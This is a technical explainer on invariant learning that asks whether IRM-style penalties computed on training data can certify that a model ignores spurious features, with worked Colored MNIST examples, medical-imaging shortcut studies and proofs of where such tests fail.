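# Can invariance tests during training certify that a model ignores spurious correlations?

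## Spurious features, training environments and invariance tests

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training models that keep working when the source of the data changes. The methods take data from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, and measure whether the same prediction rule works equally well in all of them. The hope is that a model that does well on this measure has stopped relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that link inputs to labels in the training data but do not hold everywhere.

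The usual example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so a network can score well by classifying the background, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Suppose someone trains such a network on pictures from two countries, one with somewhat more pasture than the other, and it passes the invariance test. Does passing show that the network relies on the animal and not the grass?

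The cow on the beach comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran a commercial image tagger on a few such pictures. For one of them, the top labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Their main experiment measured the effect using pictures from wildlife cameras, each of which stays in one spot, so the background hardly changes. A network that got 19% of the pictures wrong at the locations in its training data got 41% wrong at new locations in the same region.

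### Hospital traces in medical images

In medicine the background can be the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and in 1.2% of the NIH images. A separate network could name the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. Taken together, these facts make the hospital itself a diagnostic sign. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with no reference to anybody's lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

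The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, so a good part of the 0.931 very likely came from telling the hospitals apart. A further experiment supports this explanation. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, they found no significant gap between the internal and Indiana results. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose but the Indiana score did not.

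Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, and reported that their features predicted the medical centre more accurately than the cancer type. A model can encode the medical centre without its diagnoses depending on it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*. They built training sets in which diagnosis and medical centre were increasingly correlated, and kept the two uncorrelated in the test set. Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, substantially in most configurations. A standard statistical correction for differences between centres lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations.

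The evidence for a shortcut is sometimes less clear. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain on an X-ray predicts the condition only because someone has already diagnosed it. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of this shortcut in the later layers of MedCLIP, a model that pairs medical images with text. But the AUC with and without drains differed by only 0.028, and of five images they inspected themselves, three labelled "no drain" did contain one.

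### Environments, features and ordinary training

Each hospital in these studies is an *environment*, meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels. An *invariant feature* is a property of the input whose relation to the label is the same in every environment of interest. One hopes the shape of a cow is such a feature. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which environments are of interest. If the cow classifier will only be used on pastureland, grass is a good feature.

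Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, makes the same distinction for whole problems. A translation program trained on United Nations documents and tested on more of them gets new examples from the same distribution. If it is instead tested on ordinary users' requests, which have different words and shorter sentences, the distribution itself changes. Arjovsky points out that this second problem can't be solved without assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data, and every method below makes some assumptions of this kind.

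Ordinary training makes no use of environments. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools all the data and minimises the average loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are. Relying on the pasture in a picture can reduce that average as much as relying on the cow, and sometimes more. Pooling also discards the information that could distinguish the two, as Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass and 90% in another's, the difference reveals that grass is an unstable sign of a cow, but only if the two countries' pictures are kept separate.

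Modern networks are usually *overparameterised*, meaning they have enough free parameters to fit the training labels perfectly. Training often continues until they *interpolate*, or fit every training example, including mislabelled ones. Interpolating models often predict well on new data from the same source. But Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) observe in *Malign Overfitting* that methods for inducing invariance often fail to improve on naive approaches, and that this failure is especially noticeable in interpolating models.

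### Stable relations as candidates

The idea behind invariance tests comes from statistics. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causes. If environments differ only through interventions on variables other than the target, the distribution of the target given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. Relationships that omit a direct cause or include an effect of the target generally change between environments.

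Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the input variables for this property. It checks whether the target depends on the subset with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. In one of their examples, with data on yeast genes, the activity of one gene varied more after experimenters had knocked out other genes than before. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, so that second gene was a possible cause.

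The set of direct causes passes the invariance test, but other sets of variables can pass too. Peters and colleagues therefore call the members of a passing subset "plausible causal predictors" and report only the variables that appear in *every* passing subset. A variable that is not a direct cause can be reported only if the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes, so with a test at the 5% level, the reported variables are all direct causes with probability at least 95%. However, the method often reports few variables. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the intersection is empty and the method reports nothing.

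Deep learning methods keep the invariance test but do not take the intersection of the feature subsets that pass it. Testing every subset of a hundred thousand pixels is infeasible, and single pixels can hardly be considered causes. Training a network for invariance therefore yields one candidate that passes the test, and no information about the others that would pass.

Arjovsky and colleagues also had a reason to loosen the test itself. In their small example, *X₁* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X₂*, and the environments differ in how noisy *X₁* and *Y* are (variance 10 in one, 20 in the other). The best coefficient for predicting *Y* from *X₁* alone is 1 in both environments. With both inputs, the best coefficients are about 0.09 on *X₁* and 0.91 on *X₂* in the less noisy environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the noisier one. *X₁* alone is therefore the stable choice, but ERM would put most of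 the weight on *X₂* and make very poor predictions wherever something disturbs *X₂*. Although the best rule using *X₁* alone is the same in both environments, its errors are larger in the noisier one, so a test that requires identical errors would wrongly reject it.

### Colored MNIST

Most of the later argument about invariance tests goes back to one artificial dataset from the same paper. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, by the following steps:

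1. Give each image a preliminary label: class 0 for the digits 0 to 4, class 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one that the model has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for class 1 and green for class 0, but swap it with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other, 90% in the test environment.

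Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three.

That 75% is the highest accuracy a model can reach using only the digit. Even if it reads every digit correctly, it will disagree with the final label on the quarter of images where step 2 flipped the label, because the digit's shape doesn't show which labels were flipped. Colour does give some information about the flips, because step 3 derives it from the label after flipping. A model that uses only colour is right on 85% of the training images, if the two environments are equally large, and on 10% of the test images.

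Combining the two features does not help ERM. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the dataset to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour, with labels of +1 and −1. The best predictor for the pooled training data outputs 0.89 when digit and colour both indicate +1, and −0.31 when the digit indicates +1 and the colour −1. It follows the colour whenever the two disagree, so it is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

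### Four criteria and what a value of zero means

An *invariance criterion* is a mathematical condition that a predictor relying only on invariant features should satisfy across environments. An *invariance penalty* is a term added to the training loss that measures how far a model is from satisfying the criterion. *Rᵉ(f)* denotes the average loss of predictor *f* in environment *e*.

**Invariant risk minimisation (IRM).** Split the model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w* on top of it. The problem has two levels:

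minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) among all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The outer level is ordinary training. The inner level requires a single classifier on top of Φ to be the best possible one in each environment, so that fitting a separate classifier to each hospital would bring no improvement. For the common loss functions, this means that inputs with the same representation have the same average label in every environment.

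**IRMv1.** Each constraint in IRM is itself an optimisation problem, which makes the whole thing hard to solve. The practical version lets Φ output the prediction directly, multiplies it by a dummy scale *w*, and fixes that scale at 1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

The squared term is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. For the usual convex losses, a penalty of zero means that rescaling all the predictions by a common factor would not reduce the loss in any environment. This is much weaker than the IRM condition because it checks only one number per environment, whereas IRM compares all possible classifiers.

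**V-REx.** *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) penalises the variance of the losses across the *m* training environments:

minimise β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ) + Σₑ Rᵉ

Zero variance means only that the average loss is the same in every training environment. It does not show which examples the model gets wrong. The paper proves that, in linear systems, equal losses force the model to use the causal rule if there are three distinct interventions on every input variable. The criterion fails when one environment is noisier than another. A predictor that uses only invariant features then has unequal losses, and the penalty pushes the model towards predicting badly in the less noisy environment as well.

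**Matching predictions given the label.** Here the condition is that P(f(X) | Y = y, e) does not depend on *e*: among cases with the same true label, predictions have the same distribution in every environment. Research on fairness uses it with social groups in the place of environments. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call it equalised odds, and define a weaker version, equal opportunity, that covers only the favourable label. With *A* for the group and *Ŷ* for the decision, it reads

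P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In bank lending, this means that people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one whichever group they belong to. For pneumonia, it would mean that true cases are equally likely to be detected at every hospital.

The table gives these quantities for three predictors on the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, using the loss ½(prediction − label)². The digit rule outputs ±0.5 and the colour rule ±0.7, the magnitudes that minimise each rule's loss on the pooled data. The third predictor always outputs 0. In each cell, the first number is for the training environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the second is for the one where it agrees 80% of the time.

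| Quantity that must be equal, or zero for IRMv1 | Digit rule | Colour rule | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label where the feature points to +1 (IRM) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0, 0 (all inputs) |
| Derivative at scale 1 (IRMv1) | 0, 0 | −0.07, +0.07 | 0, 0 |
| Average loss (V-REx) | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.185, 0.325 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Share of true +1 cases that get +1 (equal opportunity) | 75%, 75% | 90%, 80% | equal |

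The colour rule fails on every row. Its derivatives have opposite signs because its predictions are underconfident where colour is 90% reliable and overconfident where it is 80% reliable, and no single scale suits both environments. It also has the lower loss in both, so ERM selects it. The predictor in the last column ignores its input and passes every test, so passing is not evidence of accuracy. The ordinary loss term is meant to rule out such predictors during training.

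The criteria agree on this dataset, but they can disagree on others. Suppose a pneumonia detector catches 80% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy patients at both Mount Sinai and NIH. It satisfies equalised odds. But with the prevalences that Zech and colleagues report, a positive result would be right about 81% of the time at Mount Sinai and about 9% of the time at NIH, so the detector fails the IRM condition. Its error rates also differ, at 13.4% and 10.1%, so V-REx would penalise it if the loss were the error rate. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about their own dataset: matching predictions given the label would work there because the mix of digits and the share of each label do not vary across environments, but it could fail if the mix of digits varied. Wald and colleagues study a simple linear model in which many of the criteria reduce to one requirement,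 that the classifier give no weight to the spurious direction. Outside such models, a claim that a classifier passed an invariance test needs to specify which test.

### Pressure during training and evidence afterwards

These criteria have two uses, and success in one does not imply success in the other. The first use is to influence what a model learns during training. On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained these accuracies with ERM, IRMv1, and ERM trained on greyscale copies, which have no colour to exploit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds the figures for V-REx.

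| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Both penalties evidently made the network rely much less on colour. (ERM's 87.4% exceeds the 85% that colour can deliver, probably because the network memorised some of the noisy labels, as an interpolating model does with all of them.) But the benefit is not reliable. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite for models that must work in unseen environments, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx on the Colored MNIST task when the version of each model to keep is chosen using data from the training environments.

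A penalty used in this way doesn't need a rigorous justification. It only has to help often enough, and accuracy in a new environment shows whether it did.

The second use is as evidence. After training, somebody computes the criterion on the training data, finds a value near zero, and infers that the model does not rely on the spurious feature. This is an *invariance test* in the strict sense, and it is the use that the word "certify" suggests. It needs a much stronger premise, which is that predictors that score zero are free of the spurious feature, or nearly so, and not only that invariant predictors score zero.

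Colored MNIST does not supply that premise. The evidence that the IRMv1 network has mostly stopped relying on colour is its 66.9% accuracy in a test environment where the correlation between colour and label is reversed. Arjovsky and colleagues could build that environment because they had coloured the digits themselves. A hospital with a new diagnostic model usually has no such test set, and that is when a certificate from the training data would be useful.

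Measures of this kind also cannot establish on their own that a model ignores a particular feature. Hardt and colleagues call a measure "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint statistics of the prediction, the true label and the group. They prove that situations with different underlying dependencies can produce identical joint statistics, so no oblivious measure can distinguish them. With environments as the groups, the IRMv1 penalty, V-REx and matching given the label are all oblivious, because they are calculated only from the model's outputs, the labels and the names of the environments, and not from colour, grass or the marks of a particular scanner. Inferring that a model ignores colour because its outputs behave alike across these environments therefore requires information from outside the measure. On training data, even similar behaviour across environments can mislead, since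 a large model that has fitted every label can pass while still using colour.

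## What a certificate would have to establish

A certificate is evidence that, under stated assumptions, guarantees a bound on how much a model relies on a spurious feature. Saying that a model "ignores" a feature, such as the grass behind a cow, is less precise and can mean three things. The feature may be *not encoded*, so that nobody could recover the background from the network's internal values. It may be encoded but *not used*, so that the grass affects those values but swapping it for sand would not change any prediction. Or its use may be *harmless*, meaning that the grass shifts the predictions but not enough to raise the *robust error*, which is the error in the worst environment of a stated family, including environments absent from training.

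A feature that is not encoded cannot be used, and one that is not used does no harm. Neither inference works in reverse.

### The same representation with and without the shortcut

The best-known demonstration uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Researchers score models on it by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background a model handles worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an ordinary ERM network that reached 73.8% worst-group accuracy. When they put the test birds on plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. So the network had learned to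 recognise the birds, but in the full pictures the background often had more influence on its predictions.

They then froze everything except the last layer, which turns the internal features into a score for each class, and refitted that layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. In their benchmark runs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The original last layer had relied heavily on the background, so the frozen features must have encoded it. Refitting changed only the weights on those features, so they encoded the background just as much afterwards.

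In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that last-layer retraining helped mainly when the held-out images had a better balance of groups than the training set. When the balance was the same, retraining did not improve on ERM. They had first suspected implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, but their experiments did not support that explanation. The gain came from data in which the shortcut was less reliable, and an invariance test on the original training data does not include such data.

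High worst-group accuracy does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut, either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the procedure on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appear in 46% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, and set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero. But some of the neurons that kept their weight responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. This evidence comes from heat maps, which Le and colleagues say may be inaccurate. The accuracies also suggest that the model still used the patches. After retraining, it was right on 95.8% of benign lesions with a patch and 77.7% of those without.

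Measuring how strongly a network encodes an attribute doesn't establish whether its predictions rely on that attribute. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained many chest X-ray models and varied how strongly each one encoded the patient's age. They compared models from which a separate classifier could predict age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data had no link between age and diagnosis, and by 47% when the link was strong.

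*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in an experiment on a language model. The experiment used a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity, to detect whether a statement is true. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

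A model's reliance on a spurious correlation can change without new data. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) *whitened* frozen representations, recombining and rescaling the features so that they were uncorrelated and varied equally, and then fitted linear classifiers to them. Whitening is reversible, so it preserves the information in the representation, but it removes the advantage that standard fitting gives to high-variance directions. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds but did not change significantly on MultiNLI, a sentence-comparison task in which negation words are the shortcut.

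Holstege and colleagues also prove a result that illustrates harmless use of a spurious feature. Their artificial data have one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than training examples. As the numbers of training examples and noise features grow together, the whitened classifier's weight on the spurious feature converges to a small nonzero value. In their simulation, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. With those settings, the formula gives a typical contribution to the score of about 0.97 from the core feature and 0.02 from the spurious one. Reversing the spurious feature everywhere would lower a typical score from 0.99 to 0.95 and hardly ever change an answer. But this use is harmless only within a family of environments. If a new scanner made the spurious feature fifty times stronger, its contribution would rise to about 1.05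 and outweigh the core feature.

The practical IRM criteria depend only on the model's outputs, so a passed test could at most support the claim that the model does not use a feature, or that using it is harmless in a named family of environments. It could not support the claim that the representation does not encode the feature, even though people often describe IRM as finding a representation that discards spurious features.

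### Four premises

Getting from a small value on the training data to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The value measured on the training data reflects the true distributions of the training environments.
2. A predictor that meets the criterion on those distributions does not use features whose relation to the label varies between the training environments.
3. The training environments vary every spurious feature that matters.
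4. Invariance across the training environments extends to the environments where people will use the model.

Premise 1 is about statistics. Even if a relation is identical in two environments, it will look slightly different in two finite samples. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the digit is wrong 25% of the time and the colour 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With exactly these rates, IRM finds the digit rule. They then shifted the rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling might, and the best predictor that still met the derivative condition exactly was the one that always outputs 0. A usable test must therefore tolerate values above zero. Large models cause the opposite problem, because fitting the training labels can push the measured value to zero whatever the model relies on. (See "Why a perfect fit to the training data passes automatically"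 and "Why classifiers that separate their training data can fail to be invariant".)

Premise 2 is about the criterion, and it could fail even with unlimited data. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors could survive both the IRMv1 penalty and the ordinary loss. Kamath and colleagues found that they can, in a close relative of Colored MNIST. (See "Predictors that pass the test and still use the spurious feature".)

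Premise 3 is about how someone collected or divided the data. Two random halves of one dataset count as two environments on paper, but they follow the same distribution and so expose nothing. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove for a linear model that if the environments do not vary the spurious features, it can be impossible to identify the invariant part even from unlimited data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, makes the same assumption explicit and meets it by building environments in which known shortcuts have different strengths. Nobody can do that for a shortcut they have not thought of. (See "Spurious correlations the training environments do not expose", which also examines premise 4.)

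Premise 4 is about places from which there are no data yet. Kamath and colleagues prove that it can fail even with infinitely many training environments. In their example, the environments form a continuous range, and some predictors that are invariant over the first quarter of that range are not invariant over the rest. A certificate therefore has to name the family of environments it covers. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) quotes the philosopher James Woodward to the effect that a claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete until one specifies the changes under which it holds. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, now calls the problem "doubly underspecified" because training supplies only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. "Checks on held-out data and altered inputs" covers what further data can add.

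If all four premises hold, no passing model uses the shortcut, so any of them will do. If some passing models use it and others don't, the result depends on which one training produces. The ordinary loss can sometimes determine this, as it does between the digit rule and the predictor that always outputs 0.

But even when every candidate predictor is invariant, the one with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest worst-case loss. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which two features each support an invariant predictor. One predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the training environments all come from the end of the family where the second predictor's loss is low, IRM selects that predictor, although its worst-case loss is higher.

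In an overparameterised model, many solutions fit the training labels perfectly, so the ordinary loss hardly distinguishes them. Implicit bias then determines which one training reaches. Whitening is a small example: the classifier's training labels and the information in its inputs stay the same, but a change of coordinates alters how much the fitted classifier relies on the shortcut. A certificate for such a model would need a further premise about the training procedure. (See "How training chooses among the models that pass".)

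### A case where the argument succeeds

The two-bit version of Colored MNIST is simple enough to check by hand. Write *Y* for the label, *X₁* for the digit signal, which is wrong 25% of the time, and *X₂* for the colour signal, which is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other. For a predictor *f* with loss ½(*f* − *Y*)², multiplying *f* by a scale *w* and differentiating at *w* = 1 gives

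derivative = average of *f*² − average of *f*·*Y*

For the digit-only predictor *f* = 0.5*X₁*, *f*² is always 0.25 because *X₁* is always +1 or −1. The product *X₁Y* is +1 in 75% of cases and −1 in 25%, so it averages 0.5, and *f*·*Y* averages 0.25. The derivative is therefore 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in both environments.

For the colour-only predictor *f* = 0.7*X₂*, *f*² is always 0.49. The product *X₂Y* averages 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second, which gives

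0.49 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.07 and 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.6 = +0.07

So the digit-only predictor passes and the colour-only predictor fails. All four premises hold here, if the criterion is the full IRM condition:

- The probabilities are known exactly, so there is no sampling error.
- Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors meet the condition, the digit rule and the one that always outputs 0, and neither uses colour.
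- Colour is the only spurious feature, and its error rate differs between the two environments.
- Any two different environments from this family have the same invariant predictors as the whole family, in which colour may be wrong at any rate between 0% and 100%.

The weaker derivative condition admits more predictors, but the digit rule has the lowest loss among them, so it is still the one selected.

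Now suppose the colour relation flips, so that colour is wrong 90% of the time. The digit rule's loss stays at 0.375. ERM's predictor had a much lower average loss in training, 0.218, but its loss is now 0.985, nearly twice the 0.5 that comes from always answering 0. Over half of the 0.985 comes from cases where the digit is right and the colour is wrong, which make up 67.5% of all cases.

### A small penalty needs a scale

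IRMv1 squares the derivative, so the colour-only predictor, which uses only the spurious feature, has a penalty of 0.0049 in each environment. ERM's predictor has derivatives of about −0.042 and +0.042, so its penalty is about 0.0018 in each. This predictor is wrong 90% of the time once the colours flip, but a reader who saw 0.0018 in a results table might well take it for a pass.

The size of the penalty also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of the labels. If the labels were +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, and the predictions doubled to match, every squared derivative would be 16 times as large. In training, the weight λ has to make up for the penalty's small size. For the two predictors here, ERM's has a lower IRMv1 objective than the digit rule until λ exceeds about 87.

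Sampling error can be as large as the signal. With 100 examples per environment, the squared derivative of the digit-only predictor would average about 0.0019 by chance, slightly more than the true value for ERM's predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this upward bias by multiplying the derivatives from two separate random batches, but the product still varies from sample to sample. Interpreting a penalty therefore requires at least two reference values from the same data: the penalty of a rule known to use a shortcut, and the penalty that chance would produce for a rule that does not.

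### The guarantee for linear models

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved in 2019 that invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments implies invariance across all environments. They assume that the data in every environment have the form

*Y* = γ·*Z₁* + ε, *X* = *S*(*Z₁*, *Z₂*)

*Z₁* contains the invariant features, whose weights γ are the same in every environment. *Z₂* contains the spurious features, which may correlate in any way with *Z₁* and the noise ε. The model receives only *X*, a linear mixture of *Z₁* and *Z₂* given by the matrix *S*. The noise must have mean zero and be independent of *Z₁*, and some linear map must be able to recover *Z₁* from *X*. The representation Φ is also linear, a matrix of rank *r* acting on *d* inputs, where the rank is the number of independent directions it keeps.

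The remaining assumption, *linear general position*, makes premise 3 precise. For every non-zero vector *x*, the vectors E[*XXᵀ*]*x* − E[*X*ε] from the training environments must span more than *d* − *r* dimensions, where E denotes the average in each environment. There must also be more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* environments, so the number required can grow with the number of inputs. Roughly speaking, each environment has to rule out something that the others leave open. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the matrices E[*XXᵀ*] that violate the condition have measure zero, so environments chosen at random from a continuous range would almost never violate it. Real environments need not be chosen that way, and two halves of one shuffled dataset violate the condition by design.

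Under these assumptions, a representation with a single classifier on top is invariant across the training environments if and only if it is invariant across all environments. In some of those environments *Z₂* relates to the label quite differently, so a predictor that depended on *Z₂* would not be invariant.

The theorem assumes premise 1, because it uses exact averages rather than sample estimates. For representations of rank above 1, its condition also places several constraints on each environment, while the IRMv1 penalty places only one. But the theorem may require more environments than necessary. In simulations with 20 input variables and only three environments, Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM recovered the correct weights more accurately than ERM in every set-up, usually by orders of magnitude.

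An invariant solution can be identifiable but still hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct problems where an exhaustive search would find the invariant direction from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm could, assuming a certain search problem is as hard as they believe. This is more an obstacle to training an invariant model than to testing an existing one.

The larger gap for neural networks is that the theorem covers only linear models. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend it by assuming that each environment's constraint removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations. They could not find a non-linear version of general position that provably holds almost everywhere, and left the question to future work.

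## Predictors that pass the test and still use the spurious feature

Premise 2 can fail even with unlimited data from every training environment, when overfitting is impossible. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the full IRM condition excludes every predictor that uses colour. Whether the derivative condition that people compute in practice also excludes them all depends on how reliably the digit predicts the label.

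### What the derivative condition leaves out

Full IRM compares a predictor *f* with every other function of its representation, while the derivative condition compares it only with multiples of *f*.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every predictor that passes the full condition also passes the derivative condition, because the alternatives covered by the full condition include the multiples of *f*. However, some predictors pass only the derivative condition. Giving the representation more outputs and using a larger linear classifier does not change the set of passing predictors. A representation's hundred outputs could all be copies of one number, and a linear classifier on top could then only rescale that number.

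The derivative averages *f*² − *f*·*Y* over all inputs, so a predictor that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others passes if the two errors cancel.

### A zero penalty for a predictor that uses colour

Kamath and colleagues found a case where they do cancel. They kept the two-bit data but made the digit signal wrong 10% of the time instead of 25%. Colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is the better signal in both. The table compares three predictors. The "mixed rule" is 0.625·*X₁* + 0.331·*X₂*, where *X₁* is the digit signal and *X₂* the colour signal. Cells with two numbers give one for each training environment.

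| | Digit rule | ERM | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when digit and colour both indicate +1 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Output when digit indicates +1, colour −1 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Derivative at scale 1 | 0, 0 | +0.0013, −0.0013 | 0, 0 |
| Average of *f*·*Y* | 0.640, 0.640 | 0.701, 0.676 | 0.698, 0.665 |
| Loss in training | 0.180, 0.180 | 0.150, 0.161 | 0.151, 0.167 |
| Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

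The mixed rule's outputs are, more exactly, 0.9557 and 0.2943. In the first environment, digit and colour are both right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%. Only the digit is right in 18%, and only the colour in 8%. So

average of *f*² = 0.74 × 0.9557² + 0.26 × 0.2943² ≈ 0.698

average of *f*·*Y* = 0.9557 × (0.72 − 0.02) + 0.2943 × (0.18 − 0.08) ≈ 0.698

In the second environment both averages are about 0.665. The derivative is exactly zero in each, and so is the penalty.

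The mixed rule's errors cancel in each environment. In the first, when digit and colour both indicate +1, the average label is 0.946, so the rule's output of 0.956 is slightly too high. When the colour disagrees, the average label is 0.385, so the output of 0.294 is too low. In the second environment, the average labels are 0.929 and 0.5, so both errors are larger, but they still cancel. Full IRM would reject the mixed rule because the output 0.294 corresponds to an average label of 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other.

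Training under the derivative condition selects the mixed rule, which has a lower loss than the digit rule in both environments. When the colours flip, the mixed rule does worse than ERM. (Kamath and colleagues report a loss of 0.28 for ERM after the flip, but the predictor they give has a loss of 0.30, which doesn't change the ranking.) Increasing the weight λ on the IRMv1 penalty moves the solution smoothly from ERM's predictor to the mixed rule, and the weight on colour rises from 0.25 to 0.33, so a stronger penalty makes the model rely *more* on colour.

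Adding more environments would not expose the problem. The derivative is a linear function of the colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two error rates, it is zero at all of them. The derivative, and therefore the penalty, is zero even in the flipped environment, where the mixed rule does worst and the averages of *f*² and *f*·*Y* are both about 0.235.

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, worked out when such solutions exist. Write *a* for the average of *X₁Y*, which is 1 minus twice the digit's error rate, and *b* for the average of *X₂Y*. The predictor *w₁X₁* + *w₂X₂* passes if

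*w₁*² + *w₂*² + 2*w₁w₂ab* = *w₁a* + *w₂b*

in both environments. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves 2*w₁w₂a* = *w₂*. Either *w₂* = 0, which gives the digit rule and the rule that always outputs 0, or *w₁* = 1/(2*a*), which gives

*w₂* = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4*a*²))

The square root is real and non-zero only if *a*² is greater than 1/2, which means the digit's error rate must be below 14.6% or above 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so it falls outside both ranges, but labels with less than 14.6% noise would have made the test less trustworthy. When the digit is wrong 10% of the time, the mixed rule has the lowest loss of the four solutions if the colour's error rate averages less than about 29% over the training environments. The same thing happens with the logistic loss, which is more common for classification, when the digit's error rate is below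 7.7%.

All three predictors in the table follow the digit whenever the two signals disagree, so each is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, including after the flip. The damage is to their confidence, which matters when someone acts only on confident predictions. With a threshold of 0.5, the mixed rule flags a +1 case only if both signals indicate +1. It flags 72% of +1 cases in the first training environment and 9% after the flip, while the digit rule flags 90% in both.

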